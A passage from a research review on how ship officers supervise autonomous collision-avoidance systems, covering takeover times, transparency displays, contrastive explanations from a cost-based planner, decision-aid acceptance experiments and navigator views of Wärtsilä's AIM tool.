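*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports an experiment that varied how long people had to act, giving them either 20 or 60 seconds. The 32 volunteers were experienced navigators or video gamers. Each dealt with one event that the automation detected and handed over, and one that they had to detect themselves. They performed worse when time was short and when they had no decision support system. Neither group did better overall.

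The experiment also compared 5 minutes of passive monitoring with 30. The duration affected how bored participants were but had only a minor effect on their performance. This is mildly reassuring about the start of a watch, but Bainbridge's objection concerns people who have monitored a reliable system for months, which a half-hour simulator session cannot test.

The only figures for officers who are away from the bridge when the alarm sounds are estimates from memory. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners, people qualified to command large ships, about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the call as a stand-in for an alert from an autonomous ship that needs its crew's help. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation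 in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

In the most stressful call they could remember, the captains had an average of 8.1 minutes before it was too late to act, and they used 3.1 of those minutes to get to the bridge and understand what was happening. Some captains may have had far less time than the average, and the estimates are rough because they come from 47 volunteers recalling old emergencies. The estimates also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already sitting at a console would not need to make.

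In the invented encounter, the ships start 6 miles apart and approach each other at about 17 knots, so they would close 0.85 miles during a three-minute takeover. An officer called at the start would still have ample time, but one called when the ships were 1.5 miles apart would reach a decision with only about 0.65 miles left.

The quality of the alert also affects how quickly a person can take over. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. Wróbel and colleagues note that someone taking over from an autonomous ship may have only the automated messages to rely on, at least at first. An alert that shows the proposed manoeuvre and the ships that caused it would replace some of what the junior officer now explains in person.

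### Supervising several ships

Operators ashore may have to divide their attention between vessels. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, one remote-supervision project was allowed two vessels per operator in October 2025. In the experiment with navigators and gamers, people who supervised three vessels performed worse than those who supervised one. Madsen and colleagues told participants they were in charge of eight ships, which explained why they arrived unprepared. Only one ship needed attention at a time, so the experiment did not test whether participants could handle competing demands.

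In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) recorded where a captain looked while monitoring four vessels using replayed data from real voyages. The captain wore an eye tracker and sensors for heart activity and body movement. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the water was, and mental workload stayed stable. Murai concludes that the task requires experience of the ship and the sea area.

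The captain was watching a replay and could not intervene, so the finding of a stable workload applies only to watching, not to making decisions. Two ships in the same busy strait could easily raise alerts within a minute of each other. If each alert gave the operator only one to two minutes to respond, checking one proposal properly might leave no time for the other. Under supervised autonomy, the second ship would then carry out its manoeuvre unchecked.

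## Experiments on showing the system's reasoning and its alternatives

In the 56-run experiment, navigators saw the proposed route but not the reasons for it, and they tended to take over when they could not explain it. Several research groups have built displays that show the reasons, but most have tested whether navigators understand the proposal better, not whether they make better decisions about it. In the invented encounter, for example, an officer may learn that the software proposes a turn to port because of a fishing boat to starboard. The officer still has to check that the boat is there and consider whether a wider turn to starboard would clear it.

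### Adding information in layers

A display that showed everything the software had calculated would overwhelm the operator, so designers have to decide what comes first. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, worked backwards from the decision. They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the software can avoid the collision at all, then how it reached its decision, and then what data it used. Their example is a radar screen showing a head-on encounter, with three layers of information:

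- **Decision.** The display draws the own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of six minutes, and labels it as the give-way ship. The supervisor can see that the software is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.
- **Analysis.** The target ship on a collision course appears in red, and a second ship that affected the choice of manoeuvre appears in orange. Labels give the type of encounter, and an indicator around the own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes.
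- **Input data.** Every ship the software has detected gets a marker and a classification, and a table shows the state of the sensors.

In the invented encounter, the decision layer would show the port turn, and the analysis layer would show the fishing boat in orange if it was the reason for the turn. If the input layer showed no marker for a yacht that an officer could see from the window, the officer could tell that the software had not detected it. In the 2023 study by Madsen and colleagues, all seven students said that the system should show them how it built its picture of the traffic. They rated their understanding of this at only 40% on average.

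Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested displays of this kind on 34 navigators. They prepared 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data. For the experiment, they defined a situation as complex if obstacles blocked some of the own ship's possible manoeuvres, and simple if the ship could turn freely in any direction.

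Navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more information, and their mental workload did not increase. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on understanding (level 2 of situation awareness).

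This exception is the most encouraging result, because the navigators in the 56-run experiment struggled in complex traffic to work out the reason for a route. The longer comprehension time matters less when the software detects a conflict early. If reading the reasons took an extra 30 seconds in the invented encounter, the ships would come another 0.14 miles closer, which is a small part of their initial 6-mile separation. The same delay could matter a great deal after a late alert, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when applying the design to time-critical work.

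The finding on workload may not hold for other displays. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 articles on transparency in various fields and found mixed results. Extra symbols made people look at the display for longer in one experiment, and extra text raised participants' reported workload in another. Other studies found no change or a reduction in workload.

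#### Interpreting a display is a different task from deciding

The 34 navigators had to interpret what the system showed them. In a workshop to refine the displays, the researchers also asked navigators how the system would solve the encounter, rather than how they themselves would. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, which here means how quickly navigators understood the display, not how well they chose a manoeuvre.

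A navigator could therefore score well in this experiment and still be poor at checking the system. For example, the display might show a port turn, a crossing ship in red and no other traffic. A navigator who reports that the software will turn to port to avoid the crossing ship has understood the display. But the turn needlessly crosses that ship's bow, so the navigator should reject it. Better understanding probably helps navigators notice such errors, since they can hardly judge a reason they don't know, but the experiment did not test this.

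The situations were also simpler than much real traffic. Van de Merwe and colleagues limited the situations they developed to one ship on a collision course at a time and left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of grounding. A display that makes one conflict clear may become hard to read when three ships are on collision courses at once.

### Showing how the encounter will turn out

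Suggestions from the 2023 study included a fast-forward function and an animation in two windows, one showing the proposed manoeuvre and the other showing no action. The operator would open the animation only when needed. A display like this supports projection, level 3 of situation awareness, which operators otherwise have to do in their heads.

Madsen and colleagues later tested transparency layers, which used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of the operation, in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. Madsen (2024) explains in the presentation *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that such layers follow the three levels of situation awareness. One layer might therefore show which ships the software has detected, another how it has classified the encounter, and a third where it predicts each ship will be in a few minutes.

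The researchers measured awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops the simulation, hides the displays and asks the participant what is happening, for example where the other ships are and which will come closest, then compares the answers with the state of the simulation. This is stronger evidence than a participant's own rating, because people can be confident and wrong, as two navigators in the 56-run experiment were when they created close-quarters situations. However, the technique relies on memory. An operator who can always look up a ship's speed has little need to memorise it, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the display has failed.

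Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, and Madsen's presentation calls the system's projection the most important information. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Operators may become more passive because they can watch the software's forecast instead of making their own, which gives them less reason to form an independent opinion.

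Passive decisions are sometimes right. The presentation lists better performance with the layers and refraining from intervention when necessary, but gives no figures. In one scenario of the 56-run experiment, five of the seven navigators intervened needlessly, so a display that made them more willing to wait would have helped. Such a display would have done harm in a scenario where the system's proposal was faulty.

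A display that only makes navigators intervene less often can appear to improve their accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that navigators stop 75% of faulty proposals and let through 75% of good ones. A new display then makes them intervene 20 percentage points less often, whatever the proposal, so they stop 55% of faulty proposals and let through 95% of good ones. If half the proposals are faulty, their accuracy stays at 75%. If one in twenty is faulty, it rises from 75% to 93%, although they are no better at telling good proposals from bad ones and miss nearly twice as many faults. An experiment on transparency therefore has to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

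Another weakness of the two-window animation is that it compares the proposed manoeuvre with doing nothing, which makes almost any manoeuvre look good. In the invented encounter, one window would show the ships passing a third of a mile apart, and the other more than 2 miles apart after a turn to port. An officer could easily approve the port turn without having considered starboard. To judge the proposal, the officer needs to compare it with the turn they would have made.

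### How software can explain its choice against an alternative

The display built by Jose and colleagues gives a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "Why this manoeuvre and not that one?" The second manoeuvre, used for comparison, is called the foil. Jose and colleagues cite social science research which found that people seeking an explanation usually ask questions of this form. The contrastive form also keeps the answer short, because the software needs to show only how the two manoeuvres differ.

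#### The planner and its costs

The explanations come from Johansen and colleagues' planner, which uses simulation-based model predictive control. The planner tries fixed changes to the autopilot's course and speed. For each candidate, it simulates the ship's track, predicts where the other ships will be and calculates a penalty score. The ship follows the candidate with the lowest score for five seconds before the planner repeats the search.

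The total cost of a candidate m is a sum:

total cost(m) = f₁(m) + f₂(m) + … + f₇(m)

Of the seven costs, one covers the risk of collision, two concern compliance with the COLREGs and transitions between behaviours, two penalise departures from the planned speed and course, and two penalise changes from the speed and course the planner previously chose. Because the planner adds these costs, the difference in total cost between two manoeuvres can be split into seven differences, each with a meaning that a navigator would recognise.

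#### From a cost difference to a sentence

The software produces an explanation in five steps:

1. **Find the decision point.** It simulates the encounter ahead of time, five seconds at a step, until the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. The supervisor can then read the explanation before the manoeuvre begins.
2. **Choose the foils.** One foil is always the original route. The other is a manoeuvre of a chosen type, such as a turn to port, a turn to starboard or a reduction in speed. The software takes the cheapest candidate of that type.
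3. **Compare the costs.** It subtracts each cost of the proposed manoeuvre from the same cost of the foil and keeps only the costs on which the proposal does better.
4. **Select one cost.** It picks the cost with the largest difference in the proposal's favour.
5. **Write the sentence.** It replaces the cost with a measure that navigators use and puts this into a prepared text. For collision risk, the measure is the distance at the closest point of approach. For a breach of the COLREGs, it is the number of the rule.

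The supervisor sees the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and the alternative in different colours on a map. The explanations appear beside the map, under a table of each option's courses and speeds.

#### A worked example with invented costs

Suppose that in the invented encounter the software has detected a fishing boat to starboard, and that its lowest-cost starboard turn is the 40-degree turn the officer has in mind. The costs in this table are invented, and the three costs it leaves out are zero for every manoeuvre.

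| Cost | 50° to port (proposed) | 40° to starboard (foil) | Present course (foil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 60 | 95 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Departure from the planned course | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Change from the previous course | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 84 | 125 |

The software proposes the port turn because it has the lowest total. The port turn does better than the starboard turn only on collision risk, by 56, so the software reports the passing distances in a sentence such as "The proposed turn passes 2.2 miles from the nearest ship, while a turn to starboard passes 0.3 miles from it." The officer can then check the reason for the port turn by looking for the fishing boat to starboard. That reason no longer applies if the radar echo was false.

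The sentence leaves out the 30-point penalty for breaking the rules, because the method keeps only the penalties that favour the proposal. An officer who objects to crossing ahead of the target ship therefore cannot tell whether the software applied Rule 15 but gave more weight to the fishing boat, or did not apply the rule.

The omission could also hide a danger. If the programmers had set the cost of the breach at 60 instead of 30, the port turn would total 94 and the software would propose the starboard turn, which totals 84. It would justify this choice by citing Rule 15, because the starboard turn's advantage of 60 on the rules exceeds its disadvantage of 56 on collision risk. The explanation would not mention that the ship was about to pass 0.3 miles from a fishing boat. The supervisor might still notice this on the map, but the explanation would draw attention away from it. A simple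 improvement would be to add a second sentence giving the cost on which the foil does best.

The method can also always find a reason for the proposed manoeuvre, even when the proposal is bad. The proposal has the lowest total cost, so it must do better than any foil with a higher total cost on at least one of the seven costs. An officer should therefore judge how good the reason is and give no weight to the fact that the software can offer one. A trivial reason can be very useful. If the only reason given for the port turn were that it kept closer to the planned course, the officer would know that safety did not require it.

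### What four officers did with the explanations

Jose and colleagues tested the display with four mariners who held, or had held, certificates as senior deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and decided whether to accept or decline the software's proposal. The own ship was an 8-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, which can wait much longer than a large ship before manoeuvring to avoid a collision. The software had exact data on the other ships' positions, and those ships never changed course. The officers could pause and rewind the video, though the researchers reminded them that time was short.

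All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. Three accepted the proposal in an encounter with two crossing ships, one of which had to keep clear of the own ship. In the remaining encounter, which was head-on, three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and break a rule.

The explanations could not have answered that objection, because the planner's candidates are all changes of course and speed, and none includes a radio call that would make a different manoeuvre safe. An explanation based on the planner's costs can show why one candidate ranked above another, but not whether the best solution was missing from the list.

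Only one of the four officers accepted the proposal in this encounter, and it was presumably this officer who said that the alternative had helped them decide to accept it. The comment is the study's clearest sign that an explanation affected a decision, but the researchers did not assess whether accepting was correct. They also had no comparison group that saw the same proposals without explanations.

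The officers then rated the explanations on a scale from 0 to 10. They found them useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare with the proposal. They were less certain that the information was enough to decide whether to accept the proposal. One reason may be that the display lacked aids officers normally rely on, such as a full electronic chart, radar plotting tools and a camera view. Their answers about reacting quickly also suggested extra workload. This workload finding differs from that of the 34-navigator experiment, but that experiment used another display, and reading sentences may take more effort than looking at symbols.

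Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display. The explanations might also be somewhat less useful in service than they appeared in the study, where the researchers chose the type of alternative for each encounter by hand. Software that made this choice might compare a port turn with a reduction in speed when the officer was considering a turn to starboard. Letting supervisors select the alternative, as three of the officers preferred, would avoid this. One suggested that the system could offer a first choice for the supervisor to change.

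The officers' other comments show how hard it would be to choose alternatives that suit everybody. One officer saw no need for alternatives with reduced speed because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. This is common practice, but Rule 8 sometimes requires a ship to slow down, so removing these alternatives could hide the right manoeuvre. Officers also suggested alternatives with different passing distances. These would help when a proposed turn is in the right direction but is the wrong size, such as a starboard turn that clears the target ship by only half a mile.

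### When to show an explanation

One of the four officers ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the route was clear enough without them. Another thought they could be useful when several ships were involved and might shorten reaction times. The officers did not agree on when explanations should appear. Jose and colleagues conclude that a system could provide them on demand, but they have not tested this.

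The 34-navigator experiment gives some support to a display that always shows the planned manoeuvre and keeps the reasons one touch away. Reasons took time to read but were particularly helpful for understanding complex traffic. In a simple crossing, an officer who sees a starboard turn that passes behind the target ship needs no explanation, and hiding it leaves more attention for the traffic.

Explanation on demand helps operators who are puzzled, but it does little for those who are confident and mistaken, because they don't realise that they need an explanation. The two navigators who created close-quarters situations in the 56-run experiment thought that they had understood the traffic, so they would probably not have asked. An operator who has fallen into the habit of approving every proposal would not ask either.

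A system could reduce this problem by showing some explanations without being asked, for example when a give-way ship turns to port in a crossing, when a manoeuvre responds to more than one ship, or when the second-best candidate scores almost as well as the best. In the last case, the officer would learn that a small error in the data or a slightly different weight in the cost function could have reversed the choice. But if these explanations appeared too often, operators would learn to dismiss them as they dismiss other messages, so developers would have to test the thresholds for showing them over long watches.

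One officer thought that the comparisons would be more valuable on large ships. These respond slowly, so an early choice of manoeuvre has greater consequences and is harder to undo. If the officer is right, explanations were less likely to be worth the time taken to read them on the study's 8-metre boat than they would be on a large ship. Officers on large ships also tend to have more time to read, provided that the alert comes early enough.

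### Explaining an alternative and checking one

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system proposed one manoeuvre rather than another, whereas the safety check in Huang's prototype tests whether an alternative to the proposed manoeuvre is safe.

| | Explaining a foil | Checking the operator's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the manoeuvre | The researchers chose its type, and the software chose the cheapest example | The operator |
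| Question answered | Why did the software rank it below the proposal? | Would it bring the ship too close to another? |
| Basis of the answer | The largest cost difference in the proposal's favour | The dangerous set |
| How to carry it out | Take over the ship | Enter it, and the software steers |

In the hypothetical encounter, the officer wants to turn 40 degrees to starboard. If the turn would bring the ship within the safety distance of a fishing boat, the prototype raises an alarm and the explanation gives the passing distance. If the ship would pass just outside the safety distance, the prototype raises no alarm, but the explanation still shows that turning to port would leave more room.

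If there is nothing to starboard, the check confirms that the officer's turn is safe, and the officer can order it at once. The explanation shows that the software had only a weak reason for proposing a turn to port. The officer could use that knowledge in later encounters and report the fault to someone who could correct the cost function.

An explanation can also mislead an officer into dropping a sound objection, because it gives only the reasons for the software's choice. The risk with the check is instead that an officer may assume a manoeuvre is approved when the check flags nothing.

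Combining the two would be better. An operator would enter a manoeuvre and see its closest distance to each ship, any rule it breaks, and its main advantage and disadvantage compared with the proposal. The operator could then order either manoeuvre without taking over the steering. This would give the three officers the choice of alternative they asked for, and would add little to what the software already calculates. None of these experiments has tested this combination, so it is unknown whether operators would use the extra information to correct their own mistakes or only to confirm a choice they had already made.

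### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

The experiments with navigators show that transparency can improve understanding, but they do not show that it leads to better decisions about which proposals to accept. The experiment with 34 navigators tested how they interpreted proposals, not whether they accepted the right ones. The transparency layers improved awareness unevenly and came with more passive decisions, and nobody scored the decisions that the four officers made.

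#### Accepting right and wrong advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured these decisions directly, but their participants were psychology students using a simplified ship task on their own computers. Each encounter involved one other ship. After 16 seconds, a decision aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change, and the student had eight seconds to respond. The students knew that Caskade could be wrong, but not how often.

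The first experiment had 72 students. Caskade gave wrong advice in four of the 32 encounters that called for a turn. Before starting, the students learned that Caskade weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. When its advice was correct, they followed 82% of its recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left.

Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% with 48% in an earlier study, in which Caskade did not take the rules into account. They conclude that students more readily accepted a left turn when they knew that the aid took the rules into account and still advised against following them. An officer might similarly accept a port turn more readily from a system known to apply Rule 15. But both the aid and the instructions had changed between the studies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the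 explanation. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean that acceptance did not rise. The paper reports an improvement in safety in one section and no improvement in another.

More important for an operator's role, the students followed 68% of the aid's wrong recommendations to turn and 72% of its correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing how the aid worked did not enable them to reject its errors much more often than its good advice.

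In the second experiment, half of the 56 new students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, given as a percentage. Caskade now gave wrong advice in eight of the 32 encounters that called for a turn.

| | With confidence figures | Without confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76% | 75% |
| Followed wrong advice | 61% | 51% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The figures did not help students reject wrong advice and, if anything, led them to accept more of it.

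Confidence figures could still be useful, because the ones tested here understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. In the easiest encounters, Caskade was always right but displayed a confidence of 75% to 80%. In the hardest, it was right about 59% of the time and displayed 65% to 69%. A student who saw 68% in one encounter and 76% in the next had little reason to treat the two recommendations differently. Figures closer to the actual accuracy, 100% and 59%, might have worked better.

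The definition of wrong advice is also questionable. Pharmer and colleagues defined the better turn by a combined score for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules. In the second experiment, students passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels when they followed wrong advice, but only about 21 pixels when they rejected it. By distance alone, they were safer when they followed the wrong advice. The acceptance rates are therefore better evidence of what students were willing to follow than of how well they protected the ship.

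In the first experiment, students' ratings of their trust in Caskade accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it. The share was higher in the second experiment, but still less than half. Asking navigators whether they trust a system, or like its explanations, therefore cannot replace recording which proposals they accept.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

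The students saw the aid's recommendation before they made up their minds. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order in an online survey of 66 captains, other officers and nautical students. Respondents imagined that they were the master of a ship and had arrived late on the bridge during a close encounter. They looked at chart images and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw a simulated assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

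Respondents generally found the assistant's output easy to understand, but it seldom changed what they intended to do. When asked whether it had, they gave a median answer of 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement was slightly higher in a second scenario with four more ships, a fishing vessel and a buoy.

The respondents had little reason to change their answers, because the assistant's decision was always correct and their own answers mostly matched what the researchers expected. The scores also gave them little reasoning to dispute. A high score for rudder shows that steering mattered more than speed, but not why the ship should turn one way instead of the other.

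Deciding first might protect operators from bad advice, because they would have their own manoeuvre to compare with the proposal. It might equally make them keep to a mistaken manoeuvre when the software had found a better one. The survey could not separate these effects, because it included no wrong advice and no group that saw the assistant's decision first. An experiment with both could separate them if it also scored the manoeuvres people wrote down before seeing the advice.

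## What navigators say in interviews and surveys

Navigators tend to like a collision-avoidance system when its suggestions match their own plans. In a simulator study at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, participants who saw an early suggestion that conflicted with their plan often dismissed the system, and some called it potentially dangerous. Those whose plans matched the early suggestions seemed more tolerant of later ones that differed. These findings come from group interviews reported in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022). *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) compares the same navigators' plans and tracks with the system's suggestions, so readers can check the interviews against what the navigators did.

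### Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring

They tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. AIM uses data on the traffic, the chart, the planned route and the ship's handling to suggest a change of course or speed. Wärtsilä told the researchers that the suggestions took account of the COLREGs, the risk of grounding and the way ships normally behave, but did not disclose the algorithm.

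AIM first shows a primary suggestion as a blue line on the chart. On an autonomous ship, the software would carry out this manoeuvre. The officer can open alternative suggestions beside it, such as a turn to port or a full circle to starboard. A function called "play ahead" runs a suggestion forward in time to show where the officer's ship would end up if the other ships kept their course and speed.

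If the officer accepts a suggestion, it becomes the ship's new route. An autopilot following the route then makes the turn, but the officer normally has to change speed by hand. If the officer does nothing, the ship carries on as before and AIM keeps producing new suggestions, which may differ greatly from the first. In Huang's classification, AIM offers a best manoeuvre and a list of others. Weber and colleagues do not describe a way for officers to enter their own manoeuvre for AIM to check, so an officer with a different plan would have to test it on the radar.

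Three settings change what AIM suggests:

- **Passing distance.** AIM looks for manoeuvres that keep other ships at least this far away. A larger distance usually produces a larger turn or reduction in speed. If AIM finds no solution, it lowers the distance and notifies the officer.
- **Warning time.** AIM responds to a target ship once the time to the closest point of approach falls below this limit. A longer warning time produces an earlier suggestion with a smaller turn.
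- **Action time.** This is the shortest delay before the suggested manoeuvre begins.

The researchers set these to 0.5 miles, 24 minutes and 2 minutes. In the invented encounter, the ships would pass a third of a mile apart in 21 minutes, so AIM would respond at once. By geometry alone, a starboard turn of about 3 degrees would meet the half-mile setting, but the target ship's officer would hardly notice it. A setting of 1 mile would require a turn of about 12 degrees, and 2 miles about 32. An officer who finds AIM's suggestions too timid or too drastic may therefore be objecting to a setting that someone else chose.

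#### From ports to ships

AIM developed from the trial-manoeuvre function on radars, according to Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*. With more computing power, the software could try all possible manoeuvres and pick the best, instead of testing only the one an officer entered. Ports were the first to use AIM, for managing traffic. In *A "Smart" Assistant on Board* (2021), a Wärtsilä-sponsored post in The Maritime Executive, a Wärtsilä manager expected AIM to go on sale for ships that year as a decision-support tool.

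In 2022, both Chalmers publications still described AIM as not commercially available, although Wärtsilä had already built it into a test version of its next chart software. Wärtsilä (2026) does not mention AIM in its January brochure for its electronic chart system. The premium package instead includes Trial Manoeuvring 3000, which lets the crew simulate evasive actions such as turning or stopping before carrying them out. Wärtsilä may sell AIM separately or under another name, but nothing in the brochure suggests that the version the navigators tried has become a standard product.

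### How often navigators and the system agreed

Nineteen Swedish men took part in late 2020. Seven were final-year students, and the others included ship's officers, pilots and navigation teachers. They worked in groups of three, each man alone on the bridge of his own ship, and the three ships met in the same waters. Each sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without. The weather was calm and the visibility good.

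Before each run, the participants wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the others to do. Weber and colleagues then compared these plans with AIM's first suggestions, including for runs in which the participants had not seen the suggestions.

In 44 of 56 cases, the participant and AIM picked the same ship as the main one to avoid. In 40 of 55 cases (73%), the participant planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's primary suggestion. Only 17 of these plans were virtually the same as the suggestion. In the other 23, the participant intended to act later and therefore make a larger change. The disagreement about timing is partly due to the 24-minute warning time, which the researchers chose so that suggestions would appear at the start of each run.

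Weber and colleagues also give two accounts of when the participants wrote their plans. In one, the instructor switched AIM on only after they had finished. In the other, they could consult AIM while planning, in which case some of the agreement might be due to its influence. The agreement also does not show that the manoeuvres were right, because no expert panel judged them.

In a scenario near the island of Anholt, some participants misread a crossing in which their ship had to give way. They thought the other ship was overtaking them and had to keep clear. An officer who acted on this belief would have held course when the rules required a manoeuvre. A system's suggestion to give way would have been a good reason to check again.

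#### Did the suggestions change what they did?

Weber and colleagues examined 29 runs for AIM's influence. They judged that AIM had probably influenced 11, in which the participant followed an AIM suggestion that differed from the original plan. They found no influence in 16 and could not tell in the other two.

The figure of 11 is a rough estimate. Participants also changed their plans for other reasons, such as another ship's unexpected behaviour, and might have arrived at AIM's suggestion without its help. The runs without AIM could have shown how often this happened, but Weber and colleagues do not report that comparison. The changes were also often small. Across 58 runs with and without AIM, participants followed their plan closely in 33, adapted it in 18, and carried out a manoeuvre that bore no resemblance to it in only seven.

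The results suggest that AIM did more than confirm decisions the navigators had already made. Weber and colleagues do not report whether ships with AIM passed each other more safely than ships without it, so we don't know whether AIM improved those decisions.

### Why they rejected suggestions

Some of the navigators' reasons reflected real limits in the software, and others came from misunderstanding it. AIM assumes that every other ship will hold its course and speed. It also assesses the traffic from the own ship's position, without accounting for what the other ships must do for one another. The navigators wanted it to take account of the whole situation, which they regarded as part of good seamanship.

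The participants themselves wrongly predicted what another ship would do in 42 of 109 cases, even with only three ships present. Weber and colleagues think that many participants concentrated on their own ship's encounters with the other two ships and gave less thought to the encounter between those two. The wrong predictions led to no unsafe situations, because the participants could usually adapt. Some suggested that ships should share their intended routes, which would help both the officers and the software.

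A scenario off Halland, Sweden, shows why a sound suggestion can look wrong. The own ship was overtaking a slower ship about 3 miles away, with land to starboard and a third ship approaching head-on from 12 miles. AIM's primary suggestion was a turn to port, which only one participant had considered. Rule 14 requires ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, and AIM suggested a starboard turn to the approaching ship. If the own ship and the approaching ship had both followed AIM's suggestions, they might have created a new crossing encounter.

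Yet Weber and colleagues see a case for the port turn. It would take the ship away from land and from the ship it was overtaking, and at 12 miles it is arguable whether Rule 14 applied yet. Most participants instead seem to have relied on the approaching ship to turn far enough to starboard to leave them room, which Weber and colleagues say could count as a breach of the COLREGs. Rejecting AIM's turn only because it was to port would have meant missing a reasonable option, but concern about how the approaching ship would respond was a sound objection.

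Other objections arose from how AIM presented its suggestions. Participants on a stand-on ship did not understand why it suggested any manoeuvre, since Rule 17 required them to hold their course and speed. In the scenario Weber and colleagues describe, every suggestion kept the present course and speed for at least 15 minutes, and the manoeuvre that followed was a last resort in case the other ships did not give way. Some participants mistook the full circle for an ordinary option because AIM did not label it as an emergency manoeuvre. A label such as "only if the other ship does not act" would probably have prevented both misunderstandings.

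Several participants called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it had generated a suggestion. One of the less experienced navigators objected to having another screen on the bridge and said they would not focus on it. This navigator might have ignored even an excellent suggestion, so the number of suggestions officers follow does not depend only on how much they trust the advice.

### The role they wanted

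The navigators wanted an adviser that left the decision to them. They called AIM a "buddy", an "option generator" and a "thought checker". They valued its "play ahead" feature most, because it did the calculation and showed them when they could return to their route. Most said they would like to use AIM at sea. Nearly all found it easy to use, but they also considered it a blunt tool.

The navigators expected to use AIM more in quiet waters, where there is time to plan. In busy traffic, they would rather rely on the radar and the view from the window. Wärtsilä's managers expected the opposite in 2021. One of them said in The Maritime Executive that AIM's main value was in coastal shipping, inland waterways and ports, and gave the example of ferry operators who had come to regard near misses as normal. The navigators' preference is understandable, because AIM assumes that other ships will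 hold their course, and this assumption is least reliable in crowded water. But if officers ignore the system whenever traffic is heavy, it cannot help them in the encounters they find hardest.

A thought checker is most useful when it disagrees, since a suggestion that matches the officer's plan changes nothing. The Chalmers navigators' reactions could waste this benefit. An officer who dismisses AIM after an early mismatch will pay less attention to later warnings, and one whose plan it has confirmed several times may be too ready to accept a bad suggestion. Both officers judge the system by whether it agrees with them, which works only if their own plans are right. Agreement is also weak confirmation if the officer and AIM rely on the same mistaken forecast.

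### The Antwerp survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports a survey of 66 captains, other officers and students. The survey covers more people than the Chalmers study, but they did not steer a ship as part of it. Jirak and colleagues recruited them through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni between December 2025 and April 2026. Half of those who gave their sea experience had more than six years.

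After each of the two scenarios, respondents rated 11 statements about their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5. They generally disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable (median 2) but were neutral about the favourable statements (median 3).

Trust was almost the same after the crowded second scenario as after the simple first one (p = 0.936). It also did not differ significantly by age or sea experience, though the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Because the assistant gave correct advice throughout, the stable scores suggest only that heavier traffic alone did not reduce trust. Trust did change in the experiment by Song and colleagues, where the ship sometimes turned the wrong way.

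The questionnaire statement most relevant to the operator's role was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." Jirak and colleagues chart the responses but give no average in the text. They report that this item correlated negatively with the others, which included whether the assistant was useful and whether respondents would follow it. Respondents who thought better of the assistant therefore tended to be less willing to override it. That would be sensible after long experience of reliable advice, but they had seen only a few images.

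Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. Every officer learns that they remain responsible for the ship, so agreeing with the statement is close to stating a professional duty. Agreement also doesn't show how large a difference would make an officer act. The navigators in the 56-run experiment could all honestly have agreed with the statement, although they differed widely in how often they intervened.

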